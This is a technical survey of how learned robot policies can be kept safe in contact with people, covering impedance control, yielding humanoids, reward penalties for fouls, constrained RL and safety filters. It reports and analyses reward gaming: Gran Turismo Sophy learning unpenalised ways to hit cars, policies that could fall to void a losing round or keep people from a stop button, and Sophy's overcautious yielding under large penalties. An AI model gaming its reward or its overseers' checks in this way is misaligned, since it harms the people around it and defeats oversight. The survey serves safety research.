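A robot can also detect that it has hit someone and react without waiting for the policy. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need to make its current movement and hold up the arm's weight, then compares this with the measured torque. A large difference means that something outside the robot is pushing on it. The controller may then stop the arm, pull it back, or let it go limp while still supporting its weight.

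The reflex needs a threshold because neither the calculation nor the measurement is perfect. In Margolis and colleagues' work, a network that estimated outside forces on a humanoid from its joint movements was wrong by 4 newtons on average. Errors tend to be larger in fast movement, and every step and kick also jolts a robot that plays football. Raising the threshold reduces needless stops but makes the robot slower to detect people.

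Even perfect detection comes too late to prevent a hard blow. If the 10-kilogram arm closes on a chest at 2.4 metres per second, the force passes 280 newtons less than 5 milliseconds after the first touch. In that time, motors that can brake the arm with 200 newtons slow it by only 0.1 metres per second. A reflex is much more useful against clamping. If it acts within a tenth of a second, it can free a trapped hand before ISO would count the pressure as sustained. It can also prevent a second push.

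### When the policy chooses the stiffness

Different parts of a task need different stiffness. A soft arm may be unable to move a heavy object, while a stiff one presses too hard on whatever it touches. Variable impedance control changes the stiffness during the movement, and a policy can learn when to change it.

In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) tested this with a robot arm that had to push a peg through a maze without seeing it, a task that imitates laying cables inside a wall. The arm had to touch the walls to find its way and push movable obstacles aside, but a contact force above a set threshold ended the attempt. At each step the policy chose two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre and a movement of up to 3 centimetres in each of two directions. Because the software measured each movement from the peg's current position, the policy could not build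 up a large offset against a wall. By the impedance law, the strongest steady push along one axis was about 30 newtons (1,000 newtons per metre × 0.03 metres).

A second network estimated the risk of each movement before the arm made it, and a recovery policy took over when the risk was too high. In simulation, the finished system completed all 100 runs without exceeding the force limit. An otherwise similar system with its stiffness fixed at 300 exceeded the limit least often during training, but it got stuck at the obstacles. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in four of its first five attempts. After the researchers retrained it with noise added to its simulated sensor readings, it succeeded in all six attempts.

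The policy learned to be stiff in the direction of travel and soft to the sides. It also learned to stiffen when it met an obstacle, since this helped it push through. That is the right response to a pile of bolts, but with a worker's hand or a patient's arm it would mean pushing harder against someone who resists. The maze experiments involved no people, and the policy received only forces, torques and the peg's position, which do not reveal whether an obstacle is a person. A robot that works near people therefore needs an upper limit on stiffness and offset that the policy cannot change.

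### Humanoids trained to yield

Researchers usually make humanoid policies robust by pushing the simulated robot at random and rewarding it for continuing what it was doing. A policy trained this way resists a person as it would any other disturbance. Several groups have instead trained humanoids to yield when pushed, nearly always using the Unitree G1.

Margolis and colleagues first measured the stiffness of an ordinary policy for comparison. It had been trained to copy human movements and was pushed during training, but it was rewarded only for copying accurately. When the researchers applied forces to the robot's hands in simulation, it behaved like a spring with a stiffness of about 500 newtons per metre. Their own method, SoftMimic, lets the user set the stiffness between 40 and 1,000 newtons per metre. Before training, software generated thousands of examples of how the whole body should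 adjust its movement when a given force pulls on a hand at a given stiffness. The policy received only the original movement and the robot's own joint and motion readings, but it was rewarded for matching the adjusted movement, so it had to infer from those readings that something was pulling on the robot.

The lower limit of 40 comes from the error in sensing force. With an error of 4 newtons, a softer robot would drift more than 10 centimetres from its target with nobody touching it. In simulated collisions, such as a hand clipping the corner of a table or an arm rising against a wall, the soft setting produced a little over half the force of the ordinary policy. Much of this reduction probably came in the push after contact, because the software spring has little effect in the first few milliseconds. With nothing touching the robot, the two policies were about equally accurate in walking.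 In a dance, the soft policy's average error in body position was 6.1 centimetres, against 3.0 for the ordinary policy, and a player may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

In *GentleHumanoid* (2025), Lu, Feng and colleagues added a cap on force. During training, they rewarded the policy for moving like a model in which springs pull the shoulders, elbows and hands towards their targets, while other springs imitate a person who pushes, pulls or gets in the way. When the pull towards a target exceeds a set threshold, between 5 and 15 newtons, the model scales it down to that threshold. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a 10-newton threshold, for example, the pull would stop growing once the target was more than 2 centimetres away.

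The researchers tested GentleHumanoid and two other policies on a real G1 by moving its wrist with a handheld force gauge. With a policy trained without pushes, it took 24.6 newtons to move the arm to a new position. With another, trained to move accurately while forces of up to 30 newtons acted on the robot's hands, it took 51.1. Under both policies, the robot's trunk moved instead of its arm, and the robot often began to lose its balance. With GentleHumanoid's threshold set to 10 newtons, the arm gave way at about that force in every posture and the robot stayed balanced. Training a robot to withstand pushes can therefore make it much harder for a person to move it aside.

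In a simulated hug, GentleHumanoid's hand held on with about 10 newtons when someone tried to pull free, while the policy with no push training held on with more than 20. The lower force would make it easier for a patient to pull away from a care robot. On the real robot, the force sometimes exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 newtons, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulation and the machine. That excess is harmless at these low forces. But all of these contacts were slow, so the results are weak evidence of how the robot would handle a punch or a shoulder charge.

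The newest of these policies yields with more of the robot's body. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attached a simulated spring to a randomly chosen part of the robot's trunk, arms or legs, and rewarded the policy for moving to reduce the spring's pull. They lowered the task reward during the pull and restored it afterwards. When the desired force was set to zero, they removed the task reward entirely during the pull, leaving only the reward for reducing the force and some general terms outside the task. In one pair of simulated examples, the pull on a walking robot's wrist fell from 5.2 newtons to 1.4, and the pull on its trunk fell from 17.7 to 11.5. The trunk is harder to move out of the way because the robot has to step to keep its balance.

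This arrangement removes the incentive to push back when someone pulls on the robot, but it also lets an opponent easily stop the robot from playing by holding its arm. Designers who want to win will therefore be tempted to keep some of the task reward during contact. The robot may also be hazardous when the person lets go. In CompliantBot's version for copying movements, the planned movement continues while the person holds the robot, so the arm may be far from its current target on release and could swing quickly to catch up.

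This kind of yielding is part of the policy, so unlike a mechanical limit, it does not hold for every command. The network may respond badly if a person grips the robot in a way the simulation never included. The evidence also comes mostly from a light robot. *CompliantWBC* (2026) describes a yielding policy for a 70-kilogram humanoid and contrasts it with the 35-kilogram G1 used in most earlier work. The heavier robot's mass is close to the 76 kilograms that Haddadin and colleagues proposed for a robot footballer. At twice the mass, yielding depends more on the legs, which have to keep the robot upright while its upper body gives way.

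### Ace keeps its distance

The most successful robot in competition with people, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace, avoids contact with them altogether. It has an arm with eight joints and a network of cameras that track the ball. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace learned its rally policy entirely in simulation and reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues describe the robot in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

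The policy does not control Ace's motors directly. Every 32 milliseconds it proposes a waypoint for the arm, and an optimiser turns this waypoint into a path the arm can follow. In parallel, the system computes a return path that would bring the arm to rest. If the system predicts that the arm will collide with the robot itself or with the table, it discards the new movement and the arm follows the last return path known to be safe. A bad proposal from the policy can therefore lose Ace a point at most, because the arm always has a checked way to stop.

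Kiemel and Kröger's system works on the same principle. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. Every tenth of a second, the network generates a possible movement, and the software adds a braking path that ends in a full stop and simulates both together. If the simulation shows no collision, the robot carries out the movement and stores the braking path. Otherwise, it follows the braking path it stored earlier, which has already passed the same check. The robot therefore always has a way to stop without a collision, provided that the simulation is accurate and the obstacles stay where they are.

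They tested this with a simulated two-armed humanoid whose arms had to reach as many target points as possible in eight seconds. Without the check, the trained policy reached 18.6 points per trial but caused a collision in 65% of trials. A policy trained with the check in place reached 16.1 points and caused no collisions. The policy can thus learn to work within a limit, and it performs better if the limit is there from the start of training. When the researchers added the check only after training, the robot reached 14.9 points, and the software overrode 23% of the policy's decisions, compared with 9% when the policy had trained with the check.

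The guarantee does not extend to people. Kiemel and Kröger's software needs the shape and position of every obstacle, and they point out that no system can guarantee to avoid obstacles that move arbitrarily. They suggest using virtual walls to keep the robot out of any area where things move unpredictably. Ace's matches divided the space in a similar way, partly by instructing players to stay out of the robot's half. Ace's checks cover the robot and the table, so they would not protect a player who lunged across the net, though the game rarely calls for such a lunge. In early sessions, players also wore helmets, pads and glasses, but Sony AI removed some of this equipment as it tested the robot further and obtained safety certification.

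Separation let Ace play at full speed. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press summary of the *Nature* paper. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven of the eight professionals it faced, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Some of those matches were internal assessments without outside umpires.

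To reach that level, the engineers took more than 4 kilograms off the robot's base parts and fitted stronger motors to its first two joints. Lower mass can make a collision gentler, but here the engineers used the changes to get faster acceleration and more aggressive shots. They could not have done this with a robot that had to stay within ISO's contact limits. Ace's record is therefore good evidence that a learned policy can compete safely across a table, but it is not evidence of how the policy should behave when the robot touches someone, as it would in football or wrestling, where nothing like a table separates the players.

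### Balance and momentum

For an arm bolted to a bench, the simplest response to danger is to cut the power and lock the joints with brakes, but a humanoid that does this falls over. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 170 joules, and a 70-kilogram robot releases twice as much. Only part of this energy would reach a person underneath, but ISO's limit for a brief blow to the chest corresponds to just 1.6 joules absorbed by the flesh.

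The need to balance also limits how far engineers can weaken the motors in a robot's legs, though they can still cap the arms tightly. To stand still, a 35-kilogram robot has to press on the ground with about 340 newtons, more than twice the limit for sustained force on a chest. A torque cap low enough to make the legs harmless would leave the robot unable to stand, and recovering from a stumble takes even more force.

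Return paths are also harder to provide for humanoids. They work for Ace and for Kiemel and Kröger's arms because a stationary arm is safe. A humanoid can't safely stop mid-stride, so its fallback has to be another movement, such as taking a step and then crouching. That movement requires power, a working balance controller and clear floor, and in a crowd the robot may step on someone's foot.

A moving limb also keeps moving after the controller commands it to stop. If the motors can brake a 10-kilogram arm with 200 newtons, stopping it from 2.4 metres per second takes 0.12 seconds, and the arm travels another 14 centimetres. If the robot also needs a tenth of a second to detect a person who is walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second, the arm and the person must start at least 65 centimetres apart to avoid touching.

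A kick takes a much longer distance to stop. Under the same braking force, the 4-kilogram leg from Haddadin and colleagues' football calculations, with its foot swinging at 12 metres per second, would travel another 1.4 metres. That is further than most of the swing, so once the kick is under way, neither a reflex nor a return path can stop it in time.

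## How rewards can pay for injury, and how to change them

Nothing below the policy in the control system can stop a kick in time once it has started, so safety depends heavily on which kicks, shoves and charges the policy starts, and it learns this from its reward. If the reward counts only goals or points, a foul can be the best available move. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens.

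### The price of a foul

Suppose a robot scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With an even chance of winning, it scores 0 on average. If a shove raises its chance to 65%, its average score becomes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the shove adds 0.30. Suppose the designers then subtract a penalty *c* for a foul, but their system penalises only one shove in five. The penalty lowers the score by an average of 0.2*c* per shove, so shoving still raises the robot's average score if *c* is less than 0.30/0.2 = 1.5.

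More generally, if a foul raises the chance of winning by Δ*p* and the system penalises it with probability *d*, the penalty deters the foul only if

*c* > 2Δ*p*/*d*.

The 2 is the difference in score between a win and a loss. Missed fouls lower *d* and so raise the penalty needed. If the system misses half of the shoves it used to catch, *c* has to exceed 3 instead of 1.5.

| Increase in the chance of winning | Penalty needed if the system catches every foul | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
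|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 percentage points | 0.30 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 25 percentage points | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The last figure in the table applies to the robot in the corridor game, where charging won 25 more rounds in 100 and injured the person in 5. If the designers penalise only the injuries, the penalty for each has to be more than 10 points to outweigh the extra wins. Ten points is the difference between five wins and five losses.

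A very large penalty also deters fair play. Suppose that going for the ball when another player is close raises the robot's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.10, and leads to an accidental contact one time in ten. If the penalty for each such contact is more than 1 point, the robot does better to stay away from the ball. Deterring the shove requires a penalty of more than 1.5 points, so no single penalty can stop the shove and still allow the fair challenge.

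Designers can avoid this problem by catching more shoves. If the system penalises every second shove, any penalty between 0.6 and 1 will deter shoving without stopping the robot from going for the ball. Designers can also make the robot more skilful. If it touches the other player by accident only one time in twenty, it can go for the ball under any penalty up to 2, so the penalty can be large enough to deter shoving.

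### Boxing, where the hit is the score

In boxing, hits earn the reward directly. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated Unitree G1 robots to box each other. The policy first learned to copy about 14 minutes of movement recorded from professional boxers. It then practised on an opponent that stood still, and finally fought one that was also learning.

The researchers warn that a simple reward for contact leads robots to push, lean on or bump into each other instead of punching. They therefore reward a hit only if a fist touches the opponent's trunk while moving towards it faster than a set speed, measured relative to the robot's own trunk. This rule excludes gentle contact as well as clumsy contact.

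The robot earns 50 points for landing a hit and loses 8 for taking one. The reward also adds 0.3 points for every newton by which the force on the opponent's trunk exceeds the force on the robot's own, with no upper limit. A punch of 280 newtons, ISO's limit for a brief blow to the chest, would add 84 points, and one of 560 newtons would add 168. Knocking the opponent down, which decides the bout, adds only 0.3 points, the same as one extra newton of force.

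Yin and colleagues describe the bout as a zero-sum game, but these weights don't add up to zero. If both robots land a punch, each gains 42 points before the force term is added, so they score more by trading blows than by avoiding them. The force term also has no minimum speed. As printed, it would give a robot 30 points at every step, fifty times a second, for holding a straight arm against the opponent's trunk with 100 newtons of force. The paper doesn't report this behaviour, and a separate reward for moving like the recorded boxers probably discourages it.

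In the August update of *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the policies on two real G1s, which punched each other and kept their balance. In simulation, about 69% of the finished policy's attempted punches landed, compared with 14% for a policy that learned to box by controlling the joints directly. The researchers counted a punch as landed if its force exceeded 10 newtons. On another measure, policies scored lower for staying out of range. All the opponents were robots.

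The scoring in a newer boxing task follows the likely harm to a person even more closely. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a simulation-only task called G1 Boxing. Each robot starts a 15-second round with 100,000 hit points. A punch removes 150*v*² hit points, where *v* is the speed in metres per second at which the glove closes on its target, capped at 12. A punch to the head removes 50% more. The robot's reward is 125 times the fraction of hit points it takes from its opponent, minus 125 times the fraction it loses, plus 30 for winning the round or minus 30 for losing it.

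With these numbers, a punch to the trunk at 6 metres per second earns 6.75 points, and the same punch to the head earns about 10. At 12 metres per second, the points rise to 27 and 40.5, so one very fast punch to the head earns more than winning the round. Both the reward and the energy of a blow grow with the square of its speed, so the policy earns most for the punches that would do a person the most damage. The reward also gives a bonus for hitting the head, although ISO's limits allow the least force on the face.

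This scoring is reasonable for two machines, and neither team proposed a fight with a person. But if someone put a person in the ring, the reward would still favour the fastest punches to the head. The only people who competed against a policy from Rho and colleagues' study were four players using a keyboard, who won two of 20 games of simulated sumo between four-legged robots.

A contact sport doesn't have to reward force. In a fencing task from the same study, a four-legged robot wins by touching its opponent's trunk with a front leg, and any touch above 1 newton counts the same. Training could still produce hard hits, because the reward doesn't penalize force and a fast lunge may reach the target first. Designers would need to add a penalty for force to favor light touches.

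### Early penalties in football and racing

Earlier projects in football and racing tried to discourage contact. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes small humanoids trained at Google DeepMind to play football one against one. To discourage fouls, the reward penalised a robot for moving towards its opponent when it was within a metre of it. The same reward gave scoring a goal a weight of 1,000.

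This penalty applies before the robots touch and needs no force sensor. After training, the policy's estimate of its future reward was low near the opponent. In ten trials on the real pitch, the researchers stood a motionless opponent between the robot and the ball. The robot walked round it every time and scored nine goals. Walking round an obstacle makes sense even without the penalty, so these trials don't show how much the penalty contributed.

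The penalty is the same for a fair run at the ball as for a charge if the opponent is in that direction, and a robot that stands still in the opponent's path receives no penalty. The trained robot did learn to block shots and to shield the ball with its body. Nobody tested it against a person. Each robot was 51 centimetres tall and weighed 3.5 kilograms. At its average walking speed of 0.57 metres per second, it had about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a third of what the flesh of the chest absorbs in a brief impact at ISO's limit.

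*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how penalties go wrong. It describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a policy that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. The policy's reward gave points for progress round the track and for overtaking, and subtracted points for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars.

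In organised races, stewards consider the circumstances of a collision when deciding who was to blame. The game recorded only that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the engineers first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The policy became too cautious and sometimes braked or gave way when another car came near. A version trained with very large penalties pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

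The engineers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the policy caused. They didn't have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. With every version of the rules, the policy learned to hit other cars in ways that weren't penalised. In a test just over a week before the first public race against top players, in July 2021, the policy was pushing other cars out of the way. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it.

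The final reward combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for the worst kinds. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the speed difference. On the fastest track, the engineers added another penalty for collisions that were probably the policy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The small penalty removed the loopholes because it applied to every collision, and it was low enough that the policy still raced close to other cars.

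In the first tests, a small penalty for every collision made the policy timid. Sony AI says this later stopped happening because the policy had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against a better mix of opponents. The first reason fits the arithmetic of the fair challenge, in which a more skilful player has fewer accidents and can therefore bear a larger penalty for each one. Even with the penalties unchanged, policies trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars.

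The human team won in July by 86 points to 70, and Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. But in the last race of the rematch, stewards gave Sophy's four cars two penalties for excessive contact, and the four human drivers one penalty and two warnings. When the researchers removed either the penalty that applied to any collision or all the collision penalties, test drivers and stewards judged the resulting policies much too unsporting.

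Sophy's opponents were people playing at consoles, so a crash could not hurt them. Racing policies have since improved, but still within the game. The policy in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) relies on images and consistently beats the built-in drivers of *Gran Turismo 7*.

### A reward for gentle contact

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested its policy on real people. The policy controls a small robot arm that picks objects such as screws from a person's open palm, where the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. At each step, the policy receives the gripper's position and speed and the hand's position, and chooses a small movement in three dimensions.

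The reward includes a term of 50 − *F* points at contact, where *F* is the force on the hand in newtons and 50 newtons is the researchers' threshold for discomfort. In the final version this term counts double, and reaching the object earns another 500 points. There are also smaller terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand. Without those, a contact is worth

500 + 2(50 − *F*) = 600 − 2*F*.

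A gentle contact of 10 newtons therefore earns 580 points, and one of 100 newtons earns 400. The 100-newton contact is twice the discomfort threshold but still earns far more than not reaching the object. The total becomes negative only above 300 newtons. This reward favours gentle contact because extra force lowers the total and gives the robot almost no advantage in this task.

In a contest, force can give a large advantage. Suppose a 10-newton contact gave the arm an even chance of getting the object, and pressing harder raised that chance to 65%, as the shove did. Under the same reward, the harder contact would then earn more on average at any force up to about 77 newtons, well over the threshold, so the arm would have learned to exceed its own limit.

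To choose the final mix, Mulkana and colleagues trained versions with different weights. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated attempts, although force earned it no reward. Adding the force term cut this to 13% without slowing the arm. Doubling only that term's weight made the arm too cautious. Adding the smoothness and slowing terms as well cut the share of attempts above 50 newtons to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 newtons. Much of the improvement therefore came from rewarding a slower, smoother approach rather than from penalizing force more heavily.

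The researchers compared the result with two methods of constrained training, which treat the force limit as a safety constraint separate from the reward.

| Method | Success in simulation | Attempts above 50 N | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 0.20% | 0.50 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.20% | 1.08 s |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.3% | 2.41% | 0.35 s |

The abstract gives ContactRL's success rate as 87.7%. The paper also reports a single violation in 1,000 attempts, which would be 0.1%, not 0.2%. Either way, ContactRL exceeded the limit at least as often as SAC-Lagrangian, and its advantage was in completing the task. The researchers tried five versions of their own reward and describe no similar tuning for the other two methods, so the comparison may favor ContactRL. The simulated hand was only a flat plate weighing half a kilogram.

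When the researchers added random variation to the policy's commands to imitate real conditions, the arm sometimes sped up suddenly just before contact. They concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety, so for use with people they added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. Using their figure of 0.93 kilograms for the moving mass, this limits its speed to about 0.8 metres per second. The filter slows any faster command without changing its direction.

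Twelve healthy volunteers then took part in 360 handovers, with five objects in two positions and three attempts at each combination. The peak force was below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. The cylinder and the screws produced the highest forces, and the results varied noticeably between volunteers.

The energy limit doesn't explain why these forces were so low. A gripper moving at the limit would hit the palm with about 130 newtons, according to the two-body formula with ISO's values for the hand. To keep the force below 10 newtons, the gripper would have to slow to about 6 centimetres per second. The policy probably slowed the arm far more than the filter required, although a soft palm or some give in the gripper may also have reduced the force. The sensor may also have missed some brief peaks, because it took a reading every 4 milliseconds and a sharp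 knock to the hand reaches its peak in about that time.

The volunteers also helped the robot. The researchers had told them to be careful, and some moved their hands to complete the pickup. They had reason to help, because in a separate test, only half of 30 reaches ended within a centimetre of the target. The paper gives no success rate for the real handovers. ContactRL is good evidence that a force term can teach an arm to touch a cooperative person gently at low speed, but nobody in the experiment pulled the object away, blocked the arm or tried to get to something first.

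### Choosing what to penalise

Penalising any contact is the simplest option, since a simulator registers every touch. But if a brush of the sleeve is penalised as heavily as a punch, the reward doesn't encourage a policy to be gentle when it can't avoid touching someone. The policy can also learn to win by running straight at people so that they jump aside, which incurs no penalty even if one of them falls. DeepMind's penalty for approaching an opponent covers that case, but it also discourages fair challenges.

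A penalty on force distinguishes a brush from a punch, but it is weakest against slow pushes, which can topple someone without exceeding ISO's limit for sustained contact. If the reward penalizes only peak force, a longer push adds no penalty. If it penalizes only force above a threshold, training will tend to produce a policy that pushes just below the threshold. On a real robot, the policy can also avoid the penalty by making contact with a part of the robot that has no sensor.

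Kinetic energy has the advantage that a robot can calculate it from its own speed and mass before touching anyone. Sophy's penalty for hitting a car from behind was similar, growing with the square of the speed difference. A penalty on energy discourages fast blows but has almost no effect on leaning or clamping, where the robot barely moves. If the penalty depends only on the robot's own speed, the robot can stop dead in front of a running player without being penalized. Using the closing speed instead penalizes the robot when a player runs into it, which an opponent can exploit to drive it off the ball.

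Sony AI's experience is strong evidence against relying only on a rule that penalises the robot's own fouls, although such a rule would be the fairest and would leave the robot free to play close to people. A written rule covers only the fouls its writers thought of, and a robot that tries millions of variations in training can find others. For example, a rule that always blames the player behind rewards the robot for stopping suddenly in front of someone. Human referees can recognise this trick, but they can't judge millions of simulated rounds.

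Designers can also end the match when the robot commits a foul and count it as a loss, but this penalty can never be more than the value of the match. If the robot that gains 0.30 from a shove forfeits the match whenever the system catches it, and the system catches one shove in five, its average score is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, which is still better than the 0 it would get by playing fairly. The forfeit deters the shove only if the system catches more than 23% of shoves, and it does not deter a robot that is already sure to lose.

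The rules for ending a match can also create incentives. In G1 Boxing, a robot loses 30 points for losing a round but only 3 for falling or leaving the arena, which voids the round. A robot that is behind near the end would do better to fall over, although Rho and colleagues don't report that this happened. In a match with a person, a rule that stops play when the person gets hurt and keeps the score would reward a robot in the lead for hurting them.

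The broadest option is to reward the robot for its own score plus some multiple of the person's wellbeing. This can account for harm that contact sensors don't register, such as fear, a fall while dodging or a warehouse worker's lost time. The robot in the warehouse aisle would wait if the worker's seconds counted as much as its own.

This works only as well as the measure of wellbeing, and a simulated person has only the wellbeing that the designers model. If the measure is how often people complain or press a stop button, a policy can improve its score by keeping people away from the button. If the measure includes how much people enjoy winning, the robot may learn to lose on purpose. A human opponent can also exploit a considerate robot by stepping into its path, just as Sony AI feared that drivers would exploit a car that always gave way.

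The racing results support combining a small penalty for every contact, which closes loopholes, with a steeper one that grows with speed or force. For a robot among people, designers should add penalties for falls and sustained pressure, since both can injure at low speed. They should also repeat the break-even calculation whenever the stakes change, because doubling the reward for winning doubles the penalty needed to deter the same foul. A large enough reward for winning can outweigh any penalty for injury, so designers who want to rule out an injury whatever the prize have to set the limit outside the reward.

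## Constraints and safety filters in competitive play

A safety constraint is a limit separate from the reward. The designers define what counts as a violation, and the robot must earn its reward within that limit. They can apply the limit during training, by capping the policy's total violations, or during play, with a safety filter that checks every command before it reaches the motors.

### A budget for collisions

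In constrained RL, each step has a cost as well as a reward. In the corridor game, the cost might be 1 when the robot injures the person and 0 otherwise. If *J*ᶜ(π) is the average cost per round, the training problem is to

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*ᶜ(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the budget. A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a self-adjusting penalty. The policy trains to maximise *J*(π) − λ(*J*ᶜ(π) − *d*). After each batch of rounds, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under, though never below zero. The designers no longer have to calculate a break-even penalty. If they double the reward for winning, λ rises until the penalty deters again.

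In the corridor game, running round the person wins 55 rounds in 100 and injures nobody, while charging wins 80 and injures the person in 5. With a budget of 0.01 injuries per round, the best policy still charges as often as the budget allows, which is one round in five. This causes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 injuries per round and wins 60 rounds in 100. The multiplier settles at 10, the break-even penalty for this game.

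An average also doesn't show how severe each violation is. If every collision counts as 1, an average limit of 0.01 collisions per game allows one grave collision in every hundred games, and someone who plays thirty games at that rate has a 26% chance of being in at least one. Averaging force instead of counting collisions doesn't solve this, because ninety-nine games without contact and one with a blow of 1,070 newtons average less than 11 newtons per game. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to constrained training because it can permit rare but catastrophic failures.

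The policy can also exceed its budget while the multiplier is still adjusting, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, CPO, that tries to stay within the budget throughout training. CPO limits how far each update may change the policy. It predicts from recent rounds how a change would affect reward and cost, then makes the change with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost fits the budget. The predictions are approximate, but the researchers proved that the true cost after an update is at most

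*d* + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted size of the change, γ is the discount and ε is the largest difference that the new policy's commands make to the expected future cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of only 0.001 would allow 1.4 collisions per game on top of a budget of 0.01. CPO kept to its constraints much better than this in simulated walking tasks, but the proof alone would not reassure anyone standing in front of the robot.

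The average also depends on the opponents. Suppose the training opponents come close to the robot in one game out of ten, and the robot collides with them in a tenth of those games. It then causes 0.01 collisions per game and is within budget. A person who comes close in every game would raise the figure to 0.1, ten times the budget, without any change in the policy. A budget of zero has the same weakness, because training can only confirm that no collisions occurred in the sampled rounds against the training opponents.

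### States from which a robot can stay safe

A safety filter works on single commands instead of averages. Its designers first define a safety margin *g*(*s*), a number that is negative when the robot has failed and positive otherwise. For collisions, the margin can be the gap between the robot and the person.

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, so a positive margin is not enough to ensure safety. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If a person is standing 40 centimetres ahead, no command can prevent contact. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs a gap of 1.28 metres to brake and then back away at the person's speed.

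The safety value *V*(*s*) accounts for this. It is the smallest margin that will occur from state *s* onwards if the robot does its best to stay safe and the opponent does its best to make it fail:

*V*(*s*) = min{*g*(*s*), maxₐ min_b *V*(*s*′)}.

Here *a* is the robot's command, *b* is the opponent's move, and *s*′ is the state that follows. The opponent picks *b* after seeing *a*, an advantage that no real opponent has. The states where *V*(*s*) is zero or more make up the maximal robust safe set. From any of them, the robot can stay safe whatever the opponent does. In each state, the fallback policy chooses the command with the best worst-case value.

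A guarantee that the filter will prevent collisions whatever the opponent does covers only the moves the designers allowed for. If the person can run faster than the robot can back away, or if there is a wall behind the robot, no gap is large enough and the safe set is empty. The designers then have to assume that the person will make some effort to avoid a collision, or accept that the filter cannot stop a person who is determined to collide with the robot.

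### The control barrier condition

The simplest filter passes every command until the next one would take the robot out of the safe set, and then switches to the fallback policy. A control barrier condition intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how much of the safety value the robot may use up in one step. For example, the designers might require that

*V*(*s*′) ≥ 0.9 *V*(*s*)

even after the opponent's worst move. At fifty commands a second, a robot with a value of 0.5 metres may lose 5 centimetres of it in one step, a rate of 2.5 metres per second. When only 0.1 metres remain, the permitted rate is 0.5 metres per second. The filter replaces the policy's command with the closest one that meets the condition, so the robot slows down gradually as it nears the edge of the safe set.

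Computing the exact safety value takes far too much computation for a legged robot, whose state takes dozens of numbers to describe. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with neural networks instead. One network controls the robot and is trained to keep the margin high, another controls a disturbance and is trained to lower it, and a third is trained to estimate the value of each combination of state, command and disturbance. While the robot is running, the filter needs only these networks, not the robot's equations of motion.

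The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk across a field while an adversary pushed its trunk with up to 50 newtons from any direction. A trial counted as a failure if a corner of the trunk came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter. The switching filter intervened only at the last moment, when a small error in the learned value could cause a failure. It also made the robot switch repeatedly between its task and the fallback policy without making much progress.

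The comparison probably favours the barrier filter, because the adversary in the test was the same network that the filter uses to predict the worst push. A person can also push much harder than the assumed limit of 50 newtons, beyond which even an exact safety value guarantees nothing, and the learned value is only an approximation. Oh and colleagues prove that their filter is robust to disturbances close to the one it predicts, which is much weaker than robustness to every disturbance.

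*Gameplay Filters* (2024) describes another way to check a command. While the robot runs, the software repeatedly simulates a match between the robot's fallback policy and a trained adversary, and blocks any command that would lead to failure later in the match. In tests on two real four-legged robots, this filter coped with tugging and terrain that the simulation had not included.

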